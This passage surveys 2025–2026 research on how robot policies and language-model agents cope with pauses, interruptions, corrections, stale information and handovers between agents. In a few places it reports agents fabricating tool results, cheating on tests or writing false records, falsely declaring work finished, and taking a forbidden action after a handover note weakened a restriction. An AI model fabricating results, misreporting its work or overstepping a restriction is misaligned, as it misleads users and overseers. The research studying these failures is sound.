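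That increase is only six trials out of 50, so it could be due to chance. The chunk length also changed, and longer chunks can help or harm a policy for other reasons. A third policy was also trained to predict when one part of a movement, such as reaching, gives way to the next, such as grasping. It succeeded in 66% of trials with almost the same idle time, 0.41 seconds, so better actions improved success without reducing pauses.

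Robots also run out of actions when they share a computer. In *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*, Bansal, He and colleagues (2026) used one graphics processor to control up to ten robots. In simulations where every robot needed frequent updates, robots lacked an action at about 1% of steps when two shared the processor and about 37% when ten did. A robot without an action pauses until its next chunk of actions arrives. Since that chunk is based on an image taken before or during the pause, the robot may then act on older information than usual.

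These pauses did more harm when objects were moving. In an experiment with ten real arms, nine sorted stationary bricks into bins while the tenth picked bricks off a turntable. The tenth arm sorted about four times as many bricks when the computer gave it priority as when the arms took turns, and about twice as many as when the computer always served the arms that were about to run out of actions. The other nine were no slower. Part of the gain came from shorter waits, and part may have come from fresher images. The result still fits Wen and colleagues' simulated basket experiment, where standing still mattered much more when the target was moving.

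### People who interfere with a working robot

In *PRTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a person undoes part of a robot's work. PRTS is a vision-language-action model that also learns to estimate how likely an action is to lead to the goal in its instruction. The researchers compared it with π0 and π0.5 on throwing away paper, packing shoes, placing a block and assembling gears, with roughly five trials of each task.

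In the block task, a person moved the block before the robot reached it, took it away while the robot was carrying it, or put it back at the start after the robot had placed it correctly. PRTS followed the block, abandoned movements that no longer made sense and repeated the task when necessary. In the gear task, after the robot had finished, a person returned one of the three gears to its starting place. PRTS picked up the gear and fitted it again.

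The older models did worse. π0 mostly continued with its usual sequence of movements as though nothing had changed. π0.5 could follow a block that moved before the grasp, but when someone reset the block or gear at the end, it often acted as if the task was finished. This may be a form of causal confusion, though the trials did not test that explanation. In demonstrations, the arm returns home only after completing the task, so a policy could learn to rely on the arm's position and ignore the block.

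Zhang and colleagues describe these trials as qualitative and give no table of success rates. They report that PRTS consistently recovered, but even five successes out of five would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level. Twenty out of twenty across all four tasks would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 14%. The older models were also less reliable without interference. On eleven two-armed tasks, π0 succeeded in 67.3% of trials, π0.5 in 85.5% and PRTS in 95.9%.

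The researchers credit the model's training to estimate progress towards a goal. They did not repeat the interference trials with a version that lacked this training, but they did test one in simulation. When the simulated robot started from an altered posture, the full model succeeded in 72.4% of tasks and the version without the training in 56.1%. This may be relevant to an arm that has moved during a halt, though the simulated robots were starting new tasks.

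Nobody halted the robot in the interference trials. The policy kept running and could observe the person moving the block, whereas a policy switched off during a halt observes only the result. This difference matters mainly for policies with memory.

A common measure of self-driving cars on real roads is how often a safety driver has to intervene per kilometre. If a car drives badly after the driver gives back control, the driver will intervene again, and the measure will count two interventions without recording that the first led to the second. Codevilla and colleagues designed their simulator test to resemble this measure. It ends a run at the first serious collision and starts the next from a safe position, so it does not test how well a policy continues after a takeover. Developers can use recordings of takeovers as training data, but training on them does not test how the policy behaves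 immediately afterwards.

### How far these results apply to an operator's halt

The stops in these experiments differ from an operator's halt in several ways that could affect the restart.

| | Pause between chunks | Stop chosen by a driving policy | Operator's halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Under a third of a second | Seconds, or until the time limit if the car is stuck | Seconds to hours |
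| How often | After every chunk | At lights, queues and crossings | Rarely |
| Reason visible to the policy | No | Usually | Sometimes |
| Similar examples in demonstrations | Few | Many | Few |
| Likely change in the scene | Very small | Traffic and lights change | Anything from none to a complete rearrangement |

The results on pauses between chunks are most useful for predicting the effect of losing speed and replanning. They probably overstate the total harm from a single halt, because a two-minute task with half-second chunks contains about 200 pauses, while an operator may stop the robot only once. They also omit anything that takes longer than a third of a second, such as an arm sagging or a person clearing the table.

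The inertia problem could keep a car from restarting after an external halt. A car waiting at a red light can see the light change, but a policy cannot detect that an operator has released a stop button unless developers make that signal an input. If an operator halts a car on a clear road and then releases it, the policy has a visual cue to drive but a speed of zero, which is a cue to stay still. The demonstrations contain few examples of this combination, so a policy that relies on speed could stay stopped. Speed prediction might help because it encourages the network to use the clear road as a cue, but Codevilla and colleagues did not test it after an external halt.

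Such a halt would also be a good way to study the inertia problem. When a car stays at a green light, researchers must work out whether it is responding to its own low speed or has mistaken the light for a red one. If they stopped it on an empty road with no lights or pedestrians in view, the network would have much less to misread, and a failure to set off would point more clearly to the low speed. For robot arms, a single long pause could help separate the effects that Black and colleagues' comparison combines. If the arm resumed its old chunk from rest, any loss in performance would come from the stop. If it then did worse with a new chunk than with the old one, the change of plan would be the more likely cause.

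## Language models that continue after an interruption

A language model has no speed or posture to lose when it stops. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a standard model observes tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes, but not the time between them. If the harness restores the text exactly, a pause in which nothing else changes should therefore make no difference to the model, however long it lasts.

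Most real halts also change something. The user may correct a mistake, ask a question or tell the model to hurry. Facts in the history may also go out of date. In the following tests, the same model continues with its history intact after a change of this kind.

### Stopping a model while it reasons

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models during this stage. They first let a model M finish a problem q and recorded its reasoning r and its answer a. They then went back to a point between 10% and 90% of the way through the reasoning, inserted a message i, and let the model continue from there:

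- Ordinary run: M(q) → (r, a)
- Interrupted run: M(q, first part of r, i) → (new reasoning, new answer)

The main tests used three open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, on mathematics and programming problems. The ordinary run also shows what to expect when a model is stopped and resumed with no message inserted. Any consistent difference from the ordinary run must come from the message or from the reasoning the model had to skip.

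In the harshest version, the message was a marker that ends the reasoning, so the model had to answer with what it had worked out so far. Accuracy was generally higher when the marker came later. When stopped early on a hard problem, however, models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In programming tasks, some models reasoned in the comments of the program they were writing. Like the robot that kept moving after the instruction "remain still", these models did not reliably stop when the signal to stop was only part of their input.

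A gentler message asked the model to answer faster but let it keep reasoning. On easy problems this did little harm. On harder ones, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this panic, and count a run as panic if the model uses less than 1% of its remaining space for text before it stops reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 30%, and panic accounted for up to 80% of the loss.

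On problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of runs when the request came 30% of the way through its reasoning, but in 4.6% when it came at 90%. On programming problems the rate never exceeded 8.3%. Telling a model from the start to keep its reasoning short did not prevent panicking. In AIME runs interrupted at 30%, Qwen3-8B panicked 13.1% of the time with such an instruction and 3.8% without it.

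### Corrections in the middle of reasoning

Wu and colleagues also altered benchmark problems, gave the model the altered versions, and then inserted corrections that restored the originals. In one case, the altered problem gave two sides of a triangle as 10 units, and the correction changed them to 8. A model's usual score on the original problems therefore shows how well it does with the right information from the start.

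Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. The most common cause was what the paper calls self-doubt, in which the model questions the correction and continues with the old version of the problem. Self-doubt explained roughly 80% of the errors when the correction came 30% of the way through the reasoning, even though the model had been instructed to expect updates. GPT-OSS showed little self-doubt.

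After the correction, the researchers inserted a short statement, written as if by the model, that it had verified that the update came from the user. This eliminated self-doubt on two easier sets of mathematics problems. It helped less on AIME, and Qwen3 still performed poorly with late changes to programming problems. The statement could also lead a model to accept a false correction, so a harness should insert it only after checking who sent the update.

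In most cases, continuing after the correction still took less text in total than abandoning the first attempt and restarting would have. For GPT-OSS on programming problems, the reasoning before and after the correction never totaled more than 110% of the length of an ordinary run.

### Changed requests during web tasks

An agent that works on a website may have to correct its earlier actions as well as its reasoning. *When Users Change Their Mind* tests this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on copies of a shopping site, a forum, a map and other websites. Each task has three versions, in which the user later adds a missing detail, corrects a wrong one, or retracts an unnecessary condition.

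The agent first works through the incomplete or mistaken request without interruption. The researchers then replay the first 60% of its actions, insert the user's message and let the agent continue from the same web page. The table uses the paper's counts of successes and failures to compare the interrupted runs with the uninterrupted ones. Both are scored on the user's final request.

| Model | Addition: without → with message | Revision: without → with message | Retraction: without → with message |
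|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3% → 55.2% | 2.4% → 53.9% | 30.3% → 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.3% → 44.2% | 4.2% → 41.2% | 26.1% → 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% → 38.2% | 4.8% → 37.0% | 17.6% → 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.5% → 29.7% | 1.8% → 26.1% | 16.4% → 29.7% |
| Qwen3 | 8.5% → 26.7% | 0.6% → 26.1% | 20.0% → 28.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.5% → 21.8% | 2.4% → 17.6% | 12.7% → 19.4% |

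Every model did better with the message, but this doesn't mean that interruptions help. An agent in an uninterrupted run is never told what the user finally wants, so it can succeed only if the missing information happens not to matter. The benchmark has no runs that begin with the complete request, which are needed to measure how much getting the information late hurts performance. It also has no runs that stop and continue without a message, which are needed to measure the effect of stopping itself.

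The message may have caused some harm. In the addition tasks, the six models succeeded 105 times without the message, and 20 of those successes became failures with it. Some of these failures could be due to chance, because an agent may fail a task on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. The researchers did not measure how often that happens.

Adapting took few extra steps. In the addition tasks, the average number of actions changed by −1.0 to +0.8, depending on the model, while output rose by 38 to 1,699 tokens. Most agents that adapted successfully did so within about ten actions of the message. When an agent succeeded both with and without the message, the interrupted run was on average 0.6 to 3.9 actions shorter, which suggests the agent had kept its earlier progress. Revisions changed the average by −4.4 to +1.2 actions. Retractions shortened runs by 1.7 to 8.1 actions, probably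 because the agent no longer had to meet the extra condition.

An agent can acknowledge a new instruction but fail to update its workspace to match. In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user asked it to start from a different place. It acknowledged the request but left the old starting point in the map's search form, so it reported times for the wrong journey.

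It is less clear whether the timing of the message matters. Opus succeeded in 47.3% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and in 57.0% when it came at 80%, while Sonnet's success rate fell from 47.3% to 42.4%. The paper concludes that late messages reduce performance more in weaker models, but this is doubtful because its table gives identical rows of results for different models.

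### The same instruction with and without an interruption

*EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two effects. It tested voice assistants that can listen while they speak. In the main test, the user interrupts with new information at a fixed delay after the assistant starts talking. In the control, they have the same conversation but speak only in turn. Over 48 conversations and four models, there were 92 failures with interruptions and 55 without.

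By this measure, there were about 60% as many failures without an interruption as with one. The interruption may also explain less of the difference than it seems to. The benchmark collects conversations in which at least one interrupted model appeared to fail. If the 48 failures came from this collection, some were probably bad luck, and a second attempt would have produced fewer with or without an interruption.

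After an interruption, some assistants acknowledged the new information but did not use it in their answers. One, for example, recommended a caffeinated drink just after the user had ruled out caffeine. Others stopped following a requirement they had followed before the interruption, or responded only to the interruption and dropped the original task.

### Returning to an unfinished report

*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether voice agents resume a task after an interruption. An agent looks something up and begins to read out a five-item report. A simulated user then either asks it to pause and returns later, or cuts in with a question about the report. The agent's instructions explicitly require it to resume in both cases.

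On average, agents resumed after 74% of pauses but only 49% of questions. Each percentage in the table comes from 20 conversations. An item counts as omitted if the agent did not read it out in full either before the interruption or after resuming.

| Agent (version date, 2026) | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question | Items omitted after a pause | Items omitted after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
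| GPT Live 1.0 (September) | 100% | 90% | 0% | 7% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 (October) | 95% | 55% | 6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live (September) | 90% | 70% | 43% | 66% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 (February) | 80% | 30% | 8% | 61% |
| GPT Realtime 2 (May) | 5% | 0% | 78% | 80% |

Every agent answered the question, so misunderstanding it does not explain the lower figures. He and colleagues suggest that a pause makes it clearer that the user wants the rest of the report, whereas a question gives the agent a new goal to satisfy first.

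Gemini 3.8 Live resumed after 90% of pauses but still omitted 43% of the items. An agent can send speech faster than the user's device plays it, and for four of the five agents, the test software discarded any unplayed speech when the user interrupted. An agent that counts everything it has sent as heard will then skip the discarded part of the report. Its history is intact but inaccurate, and the harness could correct it by recording how much the user heard.

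He and colleagues also tested changes that arrive while the agent's tools are still running. Their control is fairer than InterruptBench's because the agent receives the same five requests whether or not a change follows. When no change followed, agents reported every required result in 80% of conversations. This fell to 74% when the user withdrew a request, 68% when the user wanted one result first, and 59% when the user added a sixth request.

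Having to report six results instead of five explains only a small part of the last drop. If an agent reports each result independently with the same probability, an 80% chance of reporting all five implies about a 77% chance of reporting all six. Grok and Gemini also repeatedly made up results after a change, sometimes for tools that had not finished running.

### Finding the right step again

*IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 configurations of speech-capable models, including some models both with and without reasoning. The models play customer-service agents that must follow a fixed procedure, such as checking a caller's identity before changing an account. The 45 scripted conversations contain 428 interruptions. The history given to the model ends where the user interrupted, so the model does not have to work out how much the user heard.

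Another language model scores each reply on task fulfilment and recovery quality. For task fulfilment, it compares the reply with one from GPT-4o Audio, an older OpenAI model, and judges which better achieves the next goal in the procedure. For recovery quality, the reply passes only if it meets all of its two to four requirements, such as accepting a correction and continuing from the right place. In a separate study, the judging model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

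GPT Realtime 2 had the highest task-fulfilment score, winning 72.8% of its comparisons, but it passed the recovery test only 62.4% of the time. So a model can move the procedure forward and still repeat itself or ignore part of what the user said. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the highest recovery score, at 70.4%, and Qwen2-Audio-7B had the lowest, at 39.5%.

The interruption closest to a pure pause was a brief "mm-hm", which adds no instruction or information, so the agent should finish its sentence. OpenAI's models did so in only 7% to 31% of cases and the Gemini 3 models in 13% to 32%, compared with 62% to 68% for the Gemini 2.5 models. Models did better when the user added a relevant detail, with pass rates of 71% to 85%.

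These models have probably learned that a message from the user calls for a new reply, so even an empty message changes what they do next. An agent fails the test if it repeats even a few words before continuing. A harness could avoid the problem by not passing "mm-hm" to the model. Similarly, a harness that resumes an agent with a message such as "continue" is not testing a pure pause.

For 24 of 26 configurations, the chance of beating GPT-4o Audio at recovery fell as the conversation went on. At the average rates in the paper, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that won half its comparisons would win about 37% ten user messages later, while a closed model with the same starting rate would win about 46%. This shows only that the models fell behind GPT-4o Audio, whose own replies may also have changed in quality.

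### Judging whether old information is still valid

An agent's history can go out of date during a pause even though its text doesn't change. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* studies this with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations in which an agent has looked something up and the user then asks a follow-up question. The agent can answer from the history or call a tool to check again.

Each conversation comes in three versions with different gaps before the last question. For a stock price, the gaps are about three seconds, three minutes and three hours. For a university's degree requirements, they are about three minutes, three days and three months. At least five people judged each version, and the test includes only the 3,016 cases in which they clearly preferred one choice.

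The score is the average of two rates:

½ × (share of "check again" cases in which the model called a tool + share of "answer directly" cases in which it did not)

The 18 models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. A model that always checks, never checks or guesses gets 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. A score near 50% was almost inevitable, because the three versions of a conversation are then identical and the model can only guess how much time has passed.

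Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most called tools more often in both kinds of case, including those in which people thought a new check was unnecessary. Stating the length of the gap directly, for example as "2 minutes passed", raised a few models' scores by at most four percentage points, so arithmetic with dates was not the main difficulty.

Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the gap was similar. They may use the number of messages to judge how old the information is. An overnight halt adds no messages, so an agent that relies on message count would miss the delay.

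Letting Qwen3 models reason before they answered made little difference. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and fewer than 16% contained any word about time. The smaller models also sometimes acted against their reasoning. In 25% of cases, Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning ended with the conclusion that it should answer directly, but the model then called a tool.

### Prompting and training models to use the time

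Reminding the models that the environment might change and that they should be aware of the time elapsed had almost no effect. A longer prompt with example rules for when to check again raised the scores of o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models.

Training worked better. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which shows a model a preferred and a rejected response to the same conversation and makes the preferred one more likely. Let g be the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become since training began. For each pair, training minimizes:

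−log σ(β × (g for the preferred response − g for the rejected response) − δ)

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the change in probabilities counts. The margin is δ = |S − 1.5|, where S is the annotators' average score, from 0 for answering directly to 3 for calling a tool. The margin is close to zero when the annotators are nearly tied and rises to 1.5 when they are unanimous, which requires the model to separate the two responses more widely.

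After training for one pass on conversations from 50 scenarios, all five models improved greatly on 26 held-out scenarios. The paper shows the gains only in a chart. The models had between three and eight billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to much larger ones. The test also counts any attempt to call a tool, even with the wrong arguments.

In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on decisions with a definite right answer, such as whether saved data has expired. With the time written in its prompt, the model chose correctly in 98.9% of cases. A second version received the elapsed time through a separate numerical input and reached 93.1%. When the researchers gave this version the wrong times, its accuracy fell to 33.2%, so it was relying on that input. On a type of task it had not trained on, it chose correctly in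 only about half of cases. Siavoshian and colleagues point out that ordinary program code is more reliable for simple expiry checks.

Doing the comparison outside the model also helped in the appointment experiment by Su and colleagues. Their agents often noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed but still told the user to prepare for it. This error disappeared when the harness added an explicit statement that the date had passed. Models that stopped making this error often made another: they treated the appointment as kept, although the history did not record whether the user had attended.

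A harness could therefore add the current date to the history after every halt, along with a list of deadlines that have passed. The list could cover anything with a fixed expiry date, such as an access token. A stock price has no such date, so the model has to judge when to check it again, and the models in TicToc did badly at this kind of judgement.

### Older and newer models

TicToc and InterruptBench include no models from the second half of 2026, so their scores probably understate what current agents can do. In November 2026, Su and colleagues tested newer models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and still found errors about time. Wu and colleagues could not interrupt the hidden reasoning of commercial models, so they had GPT-5.4-Mini write its reasoning in its answer and again found leakage, panic and self-doubt. This setup makes the model much weaker than usual, so the findings are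 poor evidence of its ordinary behaviour.

Newer or larger models have not always handled interruptions better. GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of runs, compared with 30.7% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The Gemini 3 models did worse than their predecessors after an "mm-hm". GPT Realtime 2 almost never returned to an interrupted report, while the older GPT Realtime 1.5 usually did so after a pause. GPT Live 1.0, released later, did best, but it used a separate model for reasoning and tool use, so its advantage may come from the system around the voice model.

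*Words to World* (2026) tested some of the newest models on a related skill, scheduling actions in a simulated home that keeps changing while the agent works. Nobody interrupted the agents. Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness met all the timing requirements in 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol models in the Codex harness each did so in 8, a difference too small to rank them. Opus 5 did worse in two other harnesses, Pi and Hermes, so the harness can affect how well an agent keeps track of time.

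## Language agents that take over half-finished work

After a handover, the successor agent inherits the files, accounts and running programs as they are, and whatever record its harness passes on. From these it has to work out what its predecessor finished, what is wrong and what is still missing. The agents in InterruptBench had an easier start because they kept their full history.

### The loss of success after a handover

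*ContinuityBench* turns existing agent benchmarks into tests of interruption. An agent first attempts each task without a halt. In a second run, the test software stops the agent at a controlled point, and the task resumes from the live environment, so earlier edits, payments and messages remain in place. The tasks come from τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer; AppWorld, where it runs errands through personal apps; and TerminalBench, where it works at a command line. Each benchmark keeps its own scoring. The fall in average success from 41.7% to 28.0% means that interruption cost the two tested models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, about a third of their successes. (An unrelated paper from July 2026, also called *ContinuityBench*, studies how to move a conversation to another company's model when the first provider's service fails.)

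The benchmark's analysis of failed runs lists three patterns, whose labels are open to interpretation. "Conversational frame drift" probably means that the agent loses its place in a dialogue, for example by greeting a customer who has already explained the problem. "Recovery churn" suggests that the agent uses up its steps inspecting and repeating earlier work. "Over-steering from richer context" seems to mean that the agent follows a detailed history too closely and continues a plan it should have dropped. A better record should help with the first two problems but could make the third worse.

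### The effort of reconstructing earlier work

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work a successor has to do because its predecessor's record is missing or incomplete. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that check each fix. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, began every task. They froze its files at up to three moments in each task: after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 stopping points.

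Three successor models continued from each halt point with the same files and one of four levels of record: no record, a full log of the predecessor's actions and results, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fixed fields such as changed files, latest test result and remaining doubts. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events, where an event is one action or one tool result.

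| Successor | Files alone | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 events | 51.4%, 53 events | 50.8%, 55 events |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 39 events |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 events | 43.6%, 123 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Successors given only the files needed about as many events as the same models had needed as predecessors (medians of 107, 49 and 167), so the inherited edits apparently saved them little effort. Adding records, such as structured notes or the full log, reduced the median by 20% to 59%, but the typical saving within a matched pair of runs was smaller. The 95% confidence interval for that saving was 1% to 18% for Gemma with structured notes and 42% to 50% for Qwen with the full log.

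With the full log, the first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of notes. The full log still reduced the total text that successors processed by at least half, because they needed fewer turns. These totals don't include the text processed in writing the notes.

The gains in solved tasks were less consistent. The full log raised the success rate significantly for all three successors, but the summary and structured notes did so only for Devstral. Some of the gain came from not breaking finished work. At 61 of the 181 stopping points, the inherited files already passed the official tests. Devstral broke 23% of these solutions when it had only the files and 5% when it also had the log. Across the three successors, the log produced a net gain of 50 successes. Of these, 23 came from completing unfinished work, 15 from preserving correct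 work and 12 from repairing something the predecessor had broken.

Records were most useful after a failed test and a first attempt at a fix, when the files alone did not show what had failed or why the code had changed. At those 31 stopping points, the log raised Devstral's success rate from 19.4% to 38.7%. The most useful type of record varied by case. As the successor, Qwen solved one issue in the documentation tool Sphinx only with the log and another only with the structured notes. The notes helped because they identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the first fix.

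KC and Budathoki did not compare these runs with uninterrupted ones, so their results show how much a record helps but not how much a handover hurts performance overall.

### Starting from a failed attempt

*Recovery-Bench*, a test from the company Letta, starts agents from the environments and action histories of failed runs. To produce these runs, Letta had a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, the same family of command-line tasks that ContinuityBench uses. Five stronger models then took over the failed runs. According to Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), the five averaged 26.3% on the original benchmark but only 11.2% when they started from the failed runs.

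Part of this drop may come from the choice of tasks, because the ones GPT-4o-mini failed were probably harder than average. The ranking of the models also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest from a clean start, at 34.8%, but came third when resuming failed runs. GPT-5 came first on the failed runs, despite scoring only 20.2% from a clean start. Harder tasks could also change the ranking, so this only suggests that recovery is a separate skill.

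*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for task selection by having each agent attempt the same tasks from scratch and from a predecessor's unfinished work. It used 198 states in which the predecessor had declared its work complete but hidden tests still failed. The successor received the original request and the inherited state, with no history and no warning that anything was wrong. Success fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE, a set of long coding tasks, and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench. The ranking of the five agents on DeepSWE reversed.

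Many of the inherited solutions were nearly right, with the median DeepSWE state already passing 98.4% of its hidden tests. In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed continuations, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, although the agent could pass most of them from a clean start. Li, Liu and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that the agent treats the inherited work as a guide to what remains instead of checking it against the request. An agent halted halfway through an edit may leave more obvious gaps, so these findings apply most when somebody reopens a task that the previous agent wrongly reported as finished.

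An agent that takes over a task may complete it without correcting a mistake it inherited. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restored 129 states that each contained one uncorrected error from an agent's own work, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. Twelve models then continued from these states, mostly with another model's history. A recovery counted as complete if the model corrected the error, left protected data intact and finished the task. In conversations, the model also had to tell the user about the error.

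The best model succeeded in 16% of runs without help and 27% with repair instructions. No agent could have scored 100%, because 15 of the errors were impossible to fix. The researchers could not establish whether another 57 were fixable. On one set of tasks for which they had demonstrated a repair, telling models that something was wrong, or even where, made almost no difference. Repair instructions raised the number of corrected errors from 10 to 70 in 228 runs. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, including some duplicate payments.

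An agent that takes over a task may also notice a problem and still not fix it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes sessions in which a weaker model cheats on a coding test or writes a false record before another model takes over. Frontier models passed 81% of these takeovers, and 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In many cases the new model pointed out the cheat but left it in place.

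### Why fuller records help in some studies and hurt in others

In *Handoff Debt*, all three successor agents solved the most tasks when given the full log. In ContinuityBench, agents did better with a summary alone than with a summary plus the full action history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and type of interruption. In Recovery-Bench, models did worse with a summary than with the environment alone, and worst with the full history.

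Chance could explain much of the conflict between ContinuityBench and *Handoff Debt*. If ContinuityBench's two records were equally useful, and its 18 settings were independent and had no ties, the summary would win at least 11 of them about 24% of the time. The log's advantage in *Handoff Debt* was also modest. Each successor solved between 2 and 10 more of the 181 tasks with the log than with the summary.

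Recovery-Bench's results are harder to reconcile with those of *Handoff Debt*, but its successors were much stronger than their predecessor. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference in strength matters by switching between a cheaper and a more capable model in both directions. They used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and seven switching points, and kept the predecessor's edits in every condition. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the last column showing the successor working alone from the beginning.

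| Predecessor → successor | Full history | Predecessor's summary | Files alone | Successor from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5% | 68.8% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 → Haiku 4.5 | 65.6% | 66.8% | 60.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.0% | 79.8% | 75.4% | 63.6% |

The previous model's history hurt stronger models that took over its work and helped weaker ones. In Recovery-Bench, strong models inherited GPT-4o-mini's failures and did best without its history. In *Handoff Debt*, Devstral had the lowest success rate with the files alone and gained most from the log. A difference in ability would not explain ContinuityBench's result if each model there resumed its own work.

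*AgentBaton* (2026) supports the same explanation with a different comparison, in which the successor received the history either directly in its prompt or as a log file it could consult. A stronger successor was generally at least as accurate with the file, usually at a much lower cost. When a weaker model took over from GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3, it usually did better with the history in its prompt. Results for handovers from GPT-5.6 Sol were mixed, possibly because that model's full reasoning is hidden.

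The quality of the history may matter as much as the models' relative ability. Recovery-Bench used only histories from failed runs, whereas a third of the stopping points in *Handoff Debt* already had a correct solution. Ganz and colleagues could not separate the two factors, because a weaker model's history usually contains more mistakes.

KC and Budathoki also told successors to treat the record as historical evidence and to check important points against the files. This instruction may have kept successors from following the record too closely, but the researchers did not test a version without the instruction. Their coding agents could also check an old conclusion by running a test, which is harder to do with something a customer said earlier.

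Relative ability is the best-supported explanation, because Ganz and colleagues reversed the direction of the handover and found the same pattern in two model families. A developer should therefore give a weaker successor the full history or a good summary, while a stronger one may do better with the files and a log it can search.

When a stronger model takes over, it may do better to discard the earlier work. Restarting with Opus solved 79.2% of tasks at an average cost of $0.90, including the amount already spent on Haiku. Continuing from Haiku's full history solved 69.2% at an average cost of $1.61. With the GPT pair, restarting also solved more tasks, but it cost $0.51, compared with $0.36 for continuing.

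### What a summary can leave out

A short record can hurt a successor by dropping a fact or changing what the fact requires. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 739 synthetic tasks in which a successor had to respect earlier choices, include new facts and avoid repeating completed operations. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 42.8% of tasks with a prose summary, 52.1% with a structured record of about the same length, and 57.9% with the full history. The other five models also did better with the full history than with the structured record. The benchmark did not select failed attempts, so successors may have had fewer mistakes to copy.

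When given the correct current state directly, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 85.3% of tasks. The full history apparently contained much of the necessary information, but the model often failed to work out from it where the task stood. In 2 of 114 continuations with a structured record, the successor ignored an explicit statement that a customer's address update was complete and made the update again.

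*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines facts that are passed on in a handover but no longer presented as binding. In one example, a reviewer finds that a document needs security approval before anyone may send it outside the company. The handover note mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document.

The researchers gave two different agents 64 handover notes, most of which had weakened a restriction in this way. The agents chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The rate fell to zero when the notes again stated that the action was blocked, what was missing, who could provide it and what to do in the meantime. Telling the agents to check for authorization, without repairing the notes, reduced the rate to 1.6%. The 85.2% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the agents had been instructed not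 to treat a caveat alone as a reason to stop. Developers can still apply the remedy by recording a restriction as a condition for the next action instead of as background.

### A paid invoice and an unsent receipt

Discarding earlier work and starting again is safe only if that work had no effect outside the files. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send its receipt. The first model selects invoice INV-42, the user confirms the choice, and the payment goes through. A second model then takes over before the receipt is sent.

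If the second model starts again, it will pay the invoice a second time, which can also happen when a harness repeats completed calls after a restart. It also cannot choose a different invoice, because the user's confirmation was binding before any money moved. But if it sees the payment and just reports success, nobody will receive the receipt.

Deng and colleagues set three conditions for a valid continuation σ. Let s be the state at the handover, F the confirmed choices and completed effects, and O the obligations that are still open. Then σ must satisfy:

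Exec(σ; s) ∧ Preserve(σ; F) ∧ Complete(σ; O)

The continuation must be possible from the current state, preserve what is fixed and finish all the work that is still required. The table applies these conditions to four possible plans. In each plan, txn7.pdf is the receipt for INV-42.

| Plan | Can be executed | Preserves fixed progress | Completes what is owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay INV-42 again, then send the receipt | Yes | No | Yes |
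| Check the payment and report success | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send a receipt file that does not exist | No | Yes | No |
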